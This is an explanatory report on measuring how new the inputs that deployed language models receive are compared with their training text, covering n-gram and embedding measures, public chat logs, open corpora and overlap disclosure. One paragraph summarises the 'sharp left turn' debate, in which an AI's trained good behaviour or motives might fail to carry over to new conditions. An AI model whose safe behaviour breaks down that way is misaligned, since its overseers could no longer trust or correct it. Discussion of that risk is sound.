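# Measuring how new deployment inputs are relative to language model training text

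## What it means for text to be new to a language model

In research on language models, the novelty of an input is the degree to which it differs from the model's training text. A language model is a computer system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in answering people. They learn from trillions of words, most of them from the web. People then give them homework questions, tenancy agreements, error messages and unfinished poems. Some of this material repeats text on the web word for word, some repeats it only in substance, and some has no close precedent there. Researchers measure novelty in several ways, and the results often look contradictory, largely because "new" means something different in each.

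The measurement matters to anyone who has to predict how a model will behave on untested inputs. Developers want to know whether the solution to a problem the model solved was already in the training text, and whether future users will ask anything like the questions on a test it did well on. Unfamiliar inputs are also a known risk because, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), performance can fall abruptly when the input moves to another language or into highly specialised jargon.

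### From training text to deployment inputs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are split more. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a German title whose 12 words become 27 tokens. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, so "the water of" is a 3-gram if each word is one token. Some researchers count n-grams in words or characters instead, which changes the numbers they get.

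Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in a very large body of mostly web text, the pretraining corpus, from the tokens before it. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the right token more likely. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably do what people ask. When researchers told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

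Post-training turns this pretrained model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with responses, followed by preference training on pairs of responses, where a person or another model has picked the better one. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on problems, such as arithmetic, whose answers a program can check. The instruction data is far smaller than the pretraining corpus but looks much more like real prompts, so a request with no parallel on the web may have hundreds in the instruction data.

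Deployment inputs are the text a model receives in use, such as a user's prompt, an attached document or the output of a tool. An agent, which is a language model that can call other programs, may run a web search, read the results and search again, and each result becomes part of its input. Developers also put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text, and the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. A user might therefore type only "fix this", a phrase that must appear many times on the web, while the model also receives thousands of tokens of instructions and code that nobody else has seen. Whether the input is new then depends on how much of it one counts.

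### The three choices behind a novelty score

Computing a novelty score requires choosing a way to represent the text, a way to measure the distance between representations, and a reference corpus, which is the body of text to compare with. Different choices can make the same prompt score as almost wholly new or almost wholly familiar.

The simplest representation of a text is the string itself. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measure n-novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the reference corpus. They apply it to text that models write, but it can also be computed for text that models receive. In their toy example, the corpus is "hello" and "world", the query is "lloyd", and each character is a token. One of the query's five characters, the y, is missing from the corpus, so its 1-gram novelty is 1/5.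 Two of its four 2-grams (oy and yd), two of its three 3-grams and both of its 4-grams are also missing. The query is therefore 20%, 50%, 67% or 100% new depending on n, so a novelty figure means little without its n.

An embedding replaces the string with a vector, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the semantic novelty of a text y as its distance from the nearest document d in a corpus C:

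min over all d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here φ is the network that turns a text into a vector, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an input has the vector (1, 0) and the corpus holds two documents, with vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The cosines are 0.8 and 0, so the first document is nearest and the novelty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. This value depends on all three choices: the representation φ, the distance (one minus the cosine), and the reference corpus C. A score of 0.2 doesn't mean much by itself, because the search has biases, including a tendency to favour short documents. Davydov and colleagues therefore compare a model's scores with those of human writing from outside the corpus.

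One can also run the input through a language model and keep only the probability the model gives each token. The usual summary is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and higher values mean the text was less predictable to the model. The reference corpus is then whatever the model trained on, and nobody has to search it. Another option is to reduce the input to a label for its task, such as "translate" or "write a complaint", and look for the same label in a corpus. The distance may then be just a yes or no, and most of the difficulty is in defining the labels.

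The natural reference corpus is the model's own training data. But companies with closed models rarely publish theirs, so researchers often use a public corpus instead, and an input that is absent from the public corpus may still have been in the training data. Adding documents to a corpus can only add matches and nearer neighbours, so n-novelty and nearest-document distance fall or stay the same as the corpus grows. A score on either measure against a small corpus is therefore an upper bound on the score against any larger corpus that contains it.

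Out-of-distribution inputs, which fall outside the range of a model's training data, are hard to identify when the model has been trained on much of the web. To get clear examples, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) began with a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of GPT-4-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and added a single typo to some of the input words. A misspelt word is highly novel to this model but ordinary to one pretrained on the web.

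### Lexical, semantic and task novelty

A text has lexical novelty if its exact wording does not occur in the reference corpus. It has semantic novelty if nothing in the corpus means nearly the same thing, whatever the wording. And it has task novelty if the operation it asks for has no counterpart in the corpus, whatever the subject or the wording. All of these come in degrees. An invented prompt of an everyday sort shows how differently they can turn out:

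> My landlady Dorota wants to keep £140 of my deposit because of a scorch mark the size of a coaster next to the hob. Write her a polite email asking for it back.

Almost certainly nobody had written the prompt about Dorota before. Jurafsky and Martin, in *N-gram Language Models* (2026), explain that even the entire web is too small for counting whole sentences, because people invent new ones all the time. Much shorter combinations can be missing from a corpus too. They count the pairs formed by eight related words, including "want", "eat", "chinese" and "lunch", in 9,332 sentences from people asking about restaurants, and 32 of the 64 possible pairs never occur. Language models train on vastly larger corpora, but these also lack many longer sequences. Merrill and colleagues took Reddit posts and scientific papers more recent than the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, and found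 that only 5% of their 2-grams were missing from it, compared with 98% of their 10-grams. Sequences of that length are normally new when people write. The prompt about Dorota, for example, uses the familiar phrase "the size of a" within the unfamiliar "a scorch mark the size of a coaster next to the hob".

The prompt's semantic novelty is low. Tenants' forums contain many disputes over deposits, including some about burnt worktops, and a good embedding would place the prompt close to those posts even if it shared no run of ten words with any of them. Davydov and colleagues' main criticism of n-gram overlap is that it counts a paraphrase as new. The prompt's task novelty is even lower, since people write polite emails asking for money back in all kinds of situations. In a similar example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model that never trained on the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*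 probably trained on the same question about another book, such as *The Dream of the Red Chamber*.

Now take a prompt with plainer words:

> Here is my shopping list: milk, bread, apples. Replace each item with the other item whose name shares the fewest letters with it, then tell me what has disappeared.

The prompt's vocabulary and subject are both very common, but the operation it asks for is odd. "Milk" and "bread" have no letters in common, so they change places. "Apples" shares one letter with "milk" and two with "bread", so it becomes "milk". The list now reads "bread, milk, milk". A string search would find most of the prompt's short n-grams, and an embedding would probably place it among shopping lists and word puzzles. Neither result would show that very few people, perhaps none, had ever asked for this operation.

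It is hard to say for certain whether a task is new, because the answer depends on how finely one describes the task. Described as "edit a list", the request has millions of precedents. Described as "compare words by the letters they share", it has plenty in programming exercises, and only the full combination is rare. A description can be detailed enough to make any prompt a new task, or loose enough that no prompt is new. String search has a milder version of this problem because its results depend on the choice of n, but one can at least report the results for every n and plot the curve.

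Merrill and colleagues reason that text repeated verbatim usually repeats meaning too, so the amount of verbatim novelty in a text is conceivably an upper bound on its semantic novelty. The bound is loose if 98% of 10-grams are new anyway, and it fails for "fix this", because the same two words request something different each time. Neither semantic nor task novelty bounds the other. The shopping list is close in meaning to a great deal of existing text but involves a strange task, while a request to summarise a report of this morning's discovery involves a familiar task and new content.

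### One input and a population of inputs

A novelty score of this kind describes a single text, whereas distribution shift is a difference between two populations of inputs, those a model was trained on and those it receives in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* explains that for language models the shift can be in the language of the input, its domain or its mix of tasks. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) call the distribution of prompts before deployment P and the distribution afterwards Q. They estimate the divergence D(P, Q) from samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from each.

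A population of inputs can shift a lot without containing any novel ones. Suppose that 90% of the training prompts concern homework and 10% concern tax, and that in April the proportions reverse. Every April prompt may still closely resemble one in the training data and so get a novelty score close to zero. Yet the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share, is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that was always mediocre at tax will now give mediocre answers to most prompts, even though it was trained on similar ones. Conversely, one prompt in a private cipher among a million ordinary ones is highly novel, but it changes the total variation distance by at most one part in a million.

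Deployment inputs can also become training text. Seegmiller and Preum point out that developers often reuse real user prompts as instruction-tuning data. Last year's deployment inputs may therefore be in this year's training data. Their P consists of instruction-tuning prompts and excludes the pretraining corpus, so their D(P, Q) can be large even when similar requests are common on the web.

Distribution shift also matters in arguments about AI risk. Some people argue that the shift will be very large, because developers can train a powerful system safely only where its mistakes do little harm, so its good behaviour would have to carry over to dangerous conditions it never met in training. They sometimes cite human evolution, which shaped people in one environment before they behaved quite differently in another. Quintin Pope rejects this comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for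 the sharp left turn* (2023). (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in AI capabilities that safety training fails to keep up with.) Pope argues that because humans keep learning throughout their lives, people in the ancestral and modern environments are separate training runs, and so offer no evidence about how one trained system handles new inputs. In *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025), the dispute is about whether an AI's motives would survive repeated changes in its own ideas and available options, which is a much broader kind of shift than a change in the text of prompts.

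## Conversation logs as samples of what users send

The companies that run popular assistants hold enormous numbers of real conversations but rarely let outsiders read them, so outside researchers often use two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both come from free websites whose visitors agreed to share their chats. The collections are large, but neither is a random sample of what people send to language models, and some of their quirks can greatly change novelty scores.

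### Where the public logs come from

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, built WildChat by giving people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in return for consent to collect their conversations. The first release covers April 9, 2023 to April 30, 2024 and contains about a million conversations, roughly half in English. Users needed no account, so the main clue to who wrote what is a hashed IP address, a scrambled code for the user's network connection.

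A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 31, 2025. Despite the name, the copy that Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed contains about 3.2 million conversations. They removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks because their conversations came from too many places, were in too many languages, or were too numerous. This removed about a fifth of the conversations.

WildChat also lacks a part of the input that is hidden from users on the ChatGPT website. Ai2's chatbots accessed the models through OpenAI's API. GPT-4's responses in WildChat sometimes gave its version as GPT-3, while its responses on OpenAI's own site gave the correct version. Ai2 suggests that a system prompt on OpenAI's site may explain the difference. If so, the same question typed into ChatGPT would have reached the model with extra text.

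The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), is older and covers more models. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Visitors to the project's website could talk to one model or compare two models' answers to the same question, and they gave their consent by accepting the terms of use. Automatic detection found 154 languages, but 777,453 of the conversations were in English. The average prompt is 69.5 tokens long, so pasted contracts and long program files must be fairly rare. The researchers also tried to remove conversations with personal details, so prompts such as letters with real names and addresses are among the most likely to be missing.

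*LMSYS-Chat-1M* also reflects why people visited the site. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. This could make the inputs more or less novel, because someone testing a chatbot may invent a new puzzle or copy a well-known one from the web. Zheng and colleagues warn that their data may contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, two published tests of language models.

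### Whose prompts they are

WildChat's chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Ai2 says that most users were developers or were otherwise connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site that required registration.

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, to see how unusual WildChat's users are. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each conversation with one of nine purposes and one of thirty subjects. The subjects below differ sharply between the two services, even among people who used either service on ten days or fewer.

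| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 0.6% |

WildChat conversations resemble those of Copilot's heavy users more than those of its light users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. The divergence from WildChat was 0.34 for conversation purposes and 0.28 for subjects among light users, and 0.26 and 0.19 among heavy users, who were active on 26 days or more.

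However, the Copilot sample has biases of its own. It comes from an English-language interface in 2024, and people used it largely to look things up. Simple factual queries made up 62.4% of its tasks at the start of the study period and 49.2% at the end. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the habits of search engine users more than anything unusual about WildChat. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets as biased towards casual use. WildChat could be skewed towards both heavy users and casual use, because it includes many people who write fan fiction every night.

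Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations in the first release involve some kind of fiction, much of it from a small number of very active users. One of them asked more than 30 times for versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to end her parents' forced marriage. The web may well hold nothing close to this plot. If so, a random sample that includes six of these prompts contains one new idea counted six times.

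Users also repeat their phrasing. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users through 139,535 conversations and separated what each person asked for from the stock wording around it. Most people settled on their wording within a handful of conversations and then reused it for quite different tasks. Wording from a user's early prompts turned up again 5 to 50 times more often. A thousand prompts from fifty people are therefore much less varied than a thousand prompts from a thousand people, and a margin of error calculated as if they were independent will be too small. Drawing one prompt per user helps, but IP addresses identify users imperfectly because people change networks and whole offices share an address.

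### Templates and scripts

Some of the prompts in conversation logs probably come from programs. Naous, Laban and colleagues (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025) wanted to train a model to imitate people, so they counted the 7-grams in the opening prompts of WildChat's 478,498 English conversations and inspected the most common ones by hand. They found several templates (fixed texts in which only a few details change), one of which accounted for 81,196 conversations. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by about a fifth, to 384,336 conversations.

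Duplication is worse in the larger release. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations share its exact first 500 characters. Conversations from 774 templates make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The most frequent template, with 200,698 copies, is an instruction to play a chatty character called Zexy in a group for the game Blockman Go. Others are requests to judge whether a text is a job advertisement or to put recipe ingredients into a standard format. They look like the work of software using free access to a model, and they mostly arrive in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson leave the later data out of their main analysis. The second most frequent template, with 145,547 copies, is older and requests prompts for the image generator Midjourney, so it may well be the one that Naous and colleagues found.

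The 39% probably underestimates automated use. The definition excludes scripts that put the changing part first or use a template shorter than 500 characters. Even without the templated conversations, the late data still show implausible jumps in the number of users. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* has a milder form of the problem. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by meaning, and two clusters contained many near-identical prompts, which they suspect came from scripts.

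A single template can greatly change a novelty figure, depending on whether its text is in the reference corpus. The 81,196 conversations that use the template make up 17% of WildChat's English part. Suppose that 30% of all the other prompts have a close match in the corpus. The overall share with a match is then 42% if the template is also in the corpus and 25% if it is not.

Whether to remove duplicates depends on what the researcher wants to measure. To measure the variety of things people ask for, the researcher should count a repeated template once. A researcher studying everything a model processes has reason to keep every copy, since scripted requests are deployment inputs too, and commercial models receive many of them through their APIs. Either figure is defensible if the researcher reports which one it is. The prompts in WildChat also change over time, so the months sampled affect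 the results.

### What companies report from private logs

Companies can study far more representative conversations than these, and mostly publish the results as categories. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024) and applied to a million Claude.ai conversations. A language model reads each conversation and summarises a few features, such as what the user asked for. A clustering algorithm then groups summaries with similar embeddings. A model instructed to leave out private details names and describes each group, and sorts the groups into broader ones. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size and need not read the conversations.

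Clio derives its categories from the data. Other researchers fix the categories in advance and have a model assign each conversation to one. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues did this with ChatGPT messages in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's study of its consumer product. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming accounted for about 4% of messages.

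The newest figures come from the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to sort conversations by what Claude produced, with more than 30 categories. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These shares cover ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent product, but exclude the programming tool Claude Code. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The mix can also change within days. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

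For the previous edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled the week of February 5 to 12 and classified tasks instead of outputs. The Decoder reported that coding was the largest use, at 35%, and that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months earlier. Coding's share is therefore about 4%, a sixth or 35%, depending on the product and what is counted. The same conversation about a programming error might count as coding in one edition and as an explanation in the next.

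The labels are only moderately reliable. Hicke and Tomlinson adapted their instructions from earlier work in which GPT-4's labels agreed with a human consensus at a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 for purpose and 0.70 for subject. (Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) Their classifier also received only the first and last 2,500 characters of any message longer than 5,000. This is normally enough to recognise a request to summarise a report, but it omits most of the report, which may be the newest part of the input.

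Category shares are useful for measuring novelty mainly as a rough guide to which tasks users bring. If 15% of conversations produce documents and reports, a good part of what people ask for is a very familiar type of task. The shares contain no information about lexical novelty, because a label discards the wording. They contain little about semantic novelty, because the email to Dorota and a demand for payment from a shipping company may get the same label.

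Conversations with ordinary topic labels can still contain strange tasks. A classifier has to give every conversation a label, and Hicke and Tomlinson instructed theirs to choose "other" only if no other subject fitted. Among light users, this left 2.1% of Copilot conversations and 0.7% of WildChat conversations as "other". The shopping list whose items change places would probably be labeled as food or logic. A small "other" category therefore shows that the list of labels is broad, but it doesn't measure the share of prompts without precedent.

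To learn more, somebody would have to run a string search or an embedding comparison on the conversations themselves, which outsiders can rarely do. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, three outside research groups designed studies of Claude conversations, but Anthropic collected the data and gave them only aggregate results.

### What agents receive

Chat logs also leave out a growing part of what models read. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more and more Claude sessions are long tasks that the model carries out by itself. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt.

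Users write only part of an agent's input. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to find out why a test fails, and the agent then opens files, runs the test, reads the error messages, edits the code and tries again. To use invented but plausible figures, the request might be 20 tokens, and the system prompt and tool descriptions 3,000 together. If the agent takes ten steps, each adding 1,500 tokens of tool output and 200 tokens of the model's own writing, the input grows to 20,020 tokens. The user typed 0.1% of them, and about three quarters are tool output.

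These parts differ greatly in how new they are. A company's private code should be absent from any web corpus, although much of it may follow common patterns or copy open-source libraries. Error messages are mostly standard text with unfamiliar file names. A web page that the agent fetches could be in the training data word for word, or could have gone online that morning. The model's own earlier text did not exist when training ended, so a string search may well find no match for its longer passages, even though the model gives such text a high probability. A single novelty score for the whole input would average over these differences, and the longest tool output would dominate it.

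Few public logs seem to be available to check these guesses against. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain chats, but not an agent's files and tool outputs. Anthropic says that data on real-world AI use is concentrated in a handful of labs. Agent sessions are especially awkward to publish because they can contain customers' files. Some agent logs are public, including step-by-step logs from SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real bugs in open-source Python projects. But that code has been on the web for years, so it is a poor substitute for a private codebase.

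## Which training corpora can be searched

Only a few models have training data that anyone can search. For the rest, researchers search an open corpus instead, which can overstate or understate how new an input is to the model.

### The open corpora

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. By February 2024 it held 97 snapshots and more than 250 billion pages. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of the whole archive as about a petabyte, and the text of three snapshots from January to March 2025 as 8 to 10 terabytes each. Raw Common Crawl contains a lot of spam, navigation menus and duplicates. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that some documents appear millions of times. Corpus builders therefore filter the pages and remove duplicates, and many add text from other sources.

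The sizes below come mostly from Xu and colleagues and from Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*.

| Corpus | Size | Content | Models that trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (2020) | 387 billion tokens, 1.3 TB | Web pages, books, papers, code | Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX |
| RedPajama v1 (2023) | 1.2 trillion tokens | A reconstruction of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA | RedPajama-INCITE |
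| RedPajama v2 (2023) | 30 trillion tokens | Lightly filtered Common Crawl | |
| Dolma (2024) | 3.1 trillion tokens, 11.5 TB | Web pages (81%), code, Reddit, papers, old books | The first OLMo models |
| DCLM-baseline (2024) | 16.7 TB | Heavily filtered Common Crawl | OLMo 2, in part |
| Common Pile (2025) | 8 TB | Openly licensed and public-domain text | Comma |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | 5.9 trillion tokens | Web pages (76%), science PDFs (14%), code (7%) | Olmo 3 |

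Token counts depend on the tokenizer, which is probably why Merrill and colleagues report 334 billion tokens for the Pile. Dolma has about 3.8 bytes per token, and at that rate DCLM-baseline would have around 4.4 trillion tokens.

FineWeb-Edu, another popular corpus, consists of the Common Crawl pages that a classifier rated as educational. Few complaints about landlords appear on such pages, so it would be a poor place to look for the prompt about Dorota's scorch mark. Dolma would be much better because it contains 89 billion tokens of Reddit posts.

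### Models whose training data are open

Comparing inputs with a model's training text requires access to the corpus that model was trained on. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, needed this access to check whether models repeat their training text. They found that the requirement excludes most open-weight models, because their developers release the weights but not the training data. They used Comma with its training set of 463.6 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 32B with Dolma 3. Their third model was Comma trained further on mostly Danish text, so its reference data also had to include a Danish corpus.

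Even when training data is open, it is easy to search the wrong version. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released both a 9.3-trillion-token pool and the 5.9-trillion-token training mix they drew from it. The pool has about 10 billion documents but the mix has only 3.9 billion, so a match in the pool may come from a document that Olmo 3 never trained on. The researchers also stopped training the 32B model early, after 5.5 trillion tokens, so it never trained on about 7% of the mix.

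The largest recent release is K2-Horizon, a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of them were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The developers published 21.6 terabytes of training data, but they do not redistribute the existing public datasets or the multilingual text they also used (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Anyone who wants to search the whole corpus has to collect those separately.

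### What goes wrong with a stand-in

For a model with secret training data, an open corpus can mislead in two ways. It lacks some text that the model trained on, which makes inputs look newer than they are. It also contains text that the developer threw away, which makes inputs look more familiar than they are. If t is the share of inputs with a match in the real training data, m the share whose only match is in text missing from the open corpus, and f the share that match only text the developer left out, then a search of the open corpus finds

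t − m + f

Suppose 40% of prompts have a match in the real training data, 15% of all prompts match only its secret parts, and another 5% match only pages the developer filtered out. A search that lacks the secret parts but includes the filtered pages finds matches for 40 − 15 + 5 = 30% of prompts. This total is ten percentage points too low, but the result is wrong for 20% of prompts. Even if the two errors cancelled out in the total, the results for many individual prompts would still be wrong.

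Books are one likely source of missing text. Dolma's books are 56,000 public-domain works from Project Gutenberg, which make up 0.2% of its tokens. Soldaini and colleagues left out Books3, a collection in the Pile that was the subject of copyright lawsuits, although the first LLaMA had trained on Books3. If a user pastes in a page of a recent novel, a search of Dolma will probably find no match, whether or not the model trained on the book.

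Developers also have sources that no web crawl reaches. The transparency checklist that Islam and Zaman (2026) applied in *What Carries Forward?* includes licensed data, text from a developer's own products and services, and text written specially for training. Dolma is limited to English, and the Olmo 3 developers kept only English web pages, so a Portuguese prompt will look much newer when compared with either corpus than it would when compared with the training text of a multilingual model.

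Synthetic text, which other models generate, is now probably the largest gap. *K2-Horizon*'s pretraining data included about 10 trillion tokens of such text, and if closed developers work on anything like this scale, a web corpus lacks a large part of what their models train on. If a model has only rewritten a web page, an embedding comparison can still find the original. Invented tasks are a bigger problem. The K2-Horizon developers generated 259 million programming tasks by combining concepts with attributes chosen at random from 66 billion possible combinations. A request as odd as the shopping list whose items change places could resemble tasks in a collection like that even if nothing similar exists on the web.

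Filtering causes the opposite error, especially when the reference is raw Common Crawl. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and had 38.8 billion left after filtering out spam, adult content, repetitive text and languages other than English. A prompt that resembles spam could therefore have thousands of matches in Common Crawl and hardly any in the training data. Removing duplicates then left 9.7 billion documents, but this distorts a search less because at least one copy of each exact duplicate stays in the corpus.

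Many developers delete test questions from their training data, a step known as decontamination. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-baseline were released without this step, according to *Nemotron-CC* (2024). If a developer starts from one of these corpora and removes the test questions, someone who searches the public version will wrongly conclude that the model trained on them.

For ordinary English prompts to a large commercial model, the bigger problem is likely to be training text that the open corpora lack. These corpora are smaller than the training data of many current models and contain much less synthetic text. Novelty measured against them is therefore probably an overestimate, but it isn't a strict upper bound, because the model may not have been trained on all of their text. Novelty measured against raw Common Crawl could be too high or too low.

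### Post-training data and earlier conversations

The reference should also include post-training data, which contains the text most like real prompts. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) lists the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of the model, as 2 million prompts with responses, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Together these take up about 4.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the main pretraining mix, so searching them adds almost no work. The right post-training set depends on the version of the model. Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, shares its pretraining with Olmo 3 Instruct but has its own post-training data.

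Some of this material now enters training much earlier. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text, between pretraining and post-training. In Ettinger and colleagues' 100-billion-token midtraining mix, about 6% is instruction data and another 8% is worked reasoning that other models wrote. *K2-Horizon* includes such material in pretraining itself, where step-by-step problem solving makes up nearly 17% of the corpus. A researcher who searches only the web part of such a corpus will miss many of the training texts closest to a user's request.

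Earlier conversations are the hardest training data to account for. Seegmiller and Preum pointed out that developers often reuse real prompts for instruction tuning, and a company with a popular assistant may have far more of these than any public log contains. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that test questions sent to a model through its API may be stored and then used to train later models. The same could happen to users' prompts where the terms of service allow it. A prompt with no match in any open corpus could therefore have thousands of near-copies in the developer's logs, which outsiders cannot search.

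Before measuring how new the prompts in a public log such as WildChat are to a model, researchers have to check whether the model's developers used that log. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used WildChat as one of several sources of good text to train the classifier that scores web pages for quality. Pages with high scores were more likely to stay in the training mix, so WildChat prompts may have somewhat closer neighbours in Dolma 3 than prompts from another source would.

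### Why the end date matters

A corpus cannot contain a page that went online after its last crawl. Dolma's web pages come from 25 snapshots, the last from early 2023, and the first WildChat release begins in April 2023. A question about any event after that last snapshot will look new when compared with Dolma, even if the chatbot's model trained on hundreds of articles about the event. The opposite error occurs when the corpus ends later than the model's training data. A question about last month's election then looks familiar even though the model trained on no text about it.

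A training corpus rarely has a single end date. The main web text in Dolma 3 ends in late 2024, but its Wikipedia text ends in March 2023 and its arXiv papers in April 2023. Olmo 3's midtraining data include pages crawled as late as June 2025. *K2-V2* (2025) lists a separate date for each source, from 1919 for a collection of old books to November 2024 for a set of mathematical web pages.

A later corpus can also contain copies of the inputs themselves, because people post their prompts online. A crawl from the end of 2024, for example, may include prompts that users first typed in 2023. Such a match is evidence that training on the crawl exposed a model to the text, but not that the request had a precedent when the user wrote it. Checking for a precedent requires a corpus that ends before the conversation began.

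### What developers disclose about overlap

Developers of closed models could settle some of these questions by searching their own data. If they publish anything, it is mostly about train-test overlap, which is how much of a published test also appears in the training data. Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers, using results from before September 2024. Nine developers gave outsiders enough information to interpret their test scores. Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2 had open training data, while the developers of GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence had published an overlap analysis or described their filtering. The other 21 developers, including those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2, did not give enough information.

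This was a lenient standard, because the researchers did not judge whether a developer's method was any good. The methods also differ, so one cannot rank models by the percentages their developers report. Most developers compare n-grams of tokens, for example, while OpenAI compared strings of characters for GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to adopt a common procedure. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed some interest, but few others did.

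More recently, Islam and Zaman audited 41 open-weight releases, some with open data, from 17 model families up to August 2026. None met their criterion for disclosing train-test overlap. This criterion is much stricter than the one behind the earlier count of nine models, so the two counts don't show that disclosure fell. It gives no credit for open data alone or for figures that cover only some of the relevant tests. Comparisons between successive releases in the same family are better evidence of decline. The overall disclosure score fell in 11 of 24 such comparisons and rose in six. Meta listed the data sources and their proportions for the first Llama model, but its later reports have no equivalent list.

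Developers who release everything have improved how they check training data for test questions. Ettinger and colleagues published decon, the program they used to find test questions in Olmo 3's training data. It samples n-grams from each document at regular intervals and looks them up in a list drawn from the tests. When one matches, the program checks the n-grams on either side and removes the document if enough of them match too. The researchers ran decon on the midtraining and long-document data because earlier work suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. They did not run it on the main web mix, but anyone can search that data.

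They found that all of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had leaked into their midtraining sources. Yet the model scored better on GSM8K after they removed the leaked copies, probably because the copies were formatted differently from the test. Removing the matches lowered the score on other tests, including the reading test DROP. An overlap figure alone therefore doesn't show how much a score is inflated.

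Other developers have also used the program. *FLUX* (2026) ran it on about 62 million documents and found 243 that overlapped with tests. *K2-Horizon* gives the most detailed account, based on a scan of all the training data. It reports the number of matches for each test, with a total of 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and 84.6% of the matches involve two related tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The developers removed these documents, but they warn that the method misses paraphrased or translated questions. The information can be hard to find for other models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) found it for one version of Olmo 3 scattered across model cards, dataset cards and figure captions.

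## How exact search over trillions of tokens works

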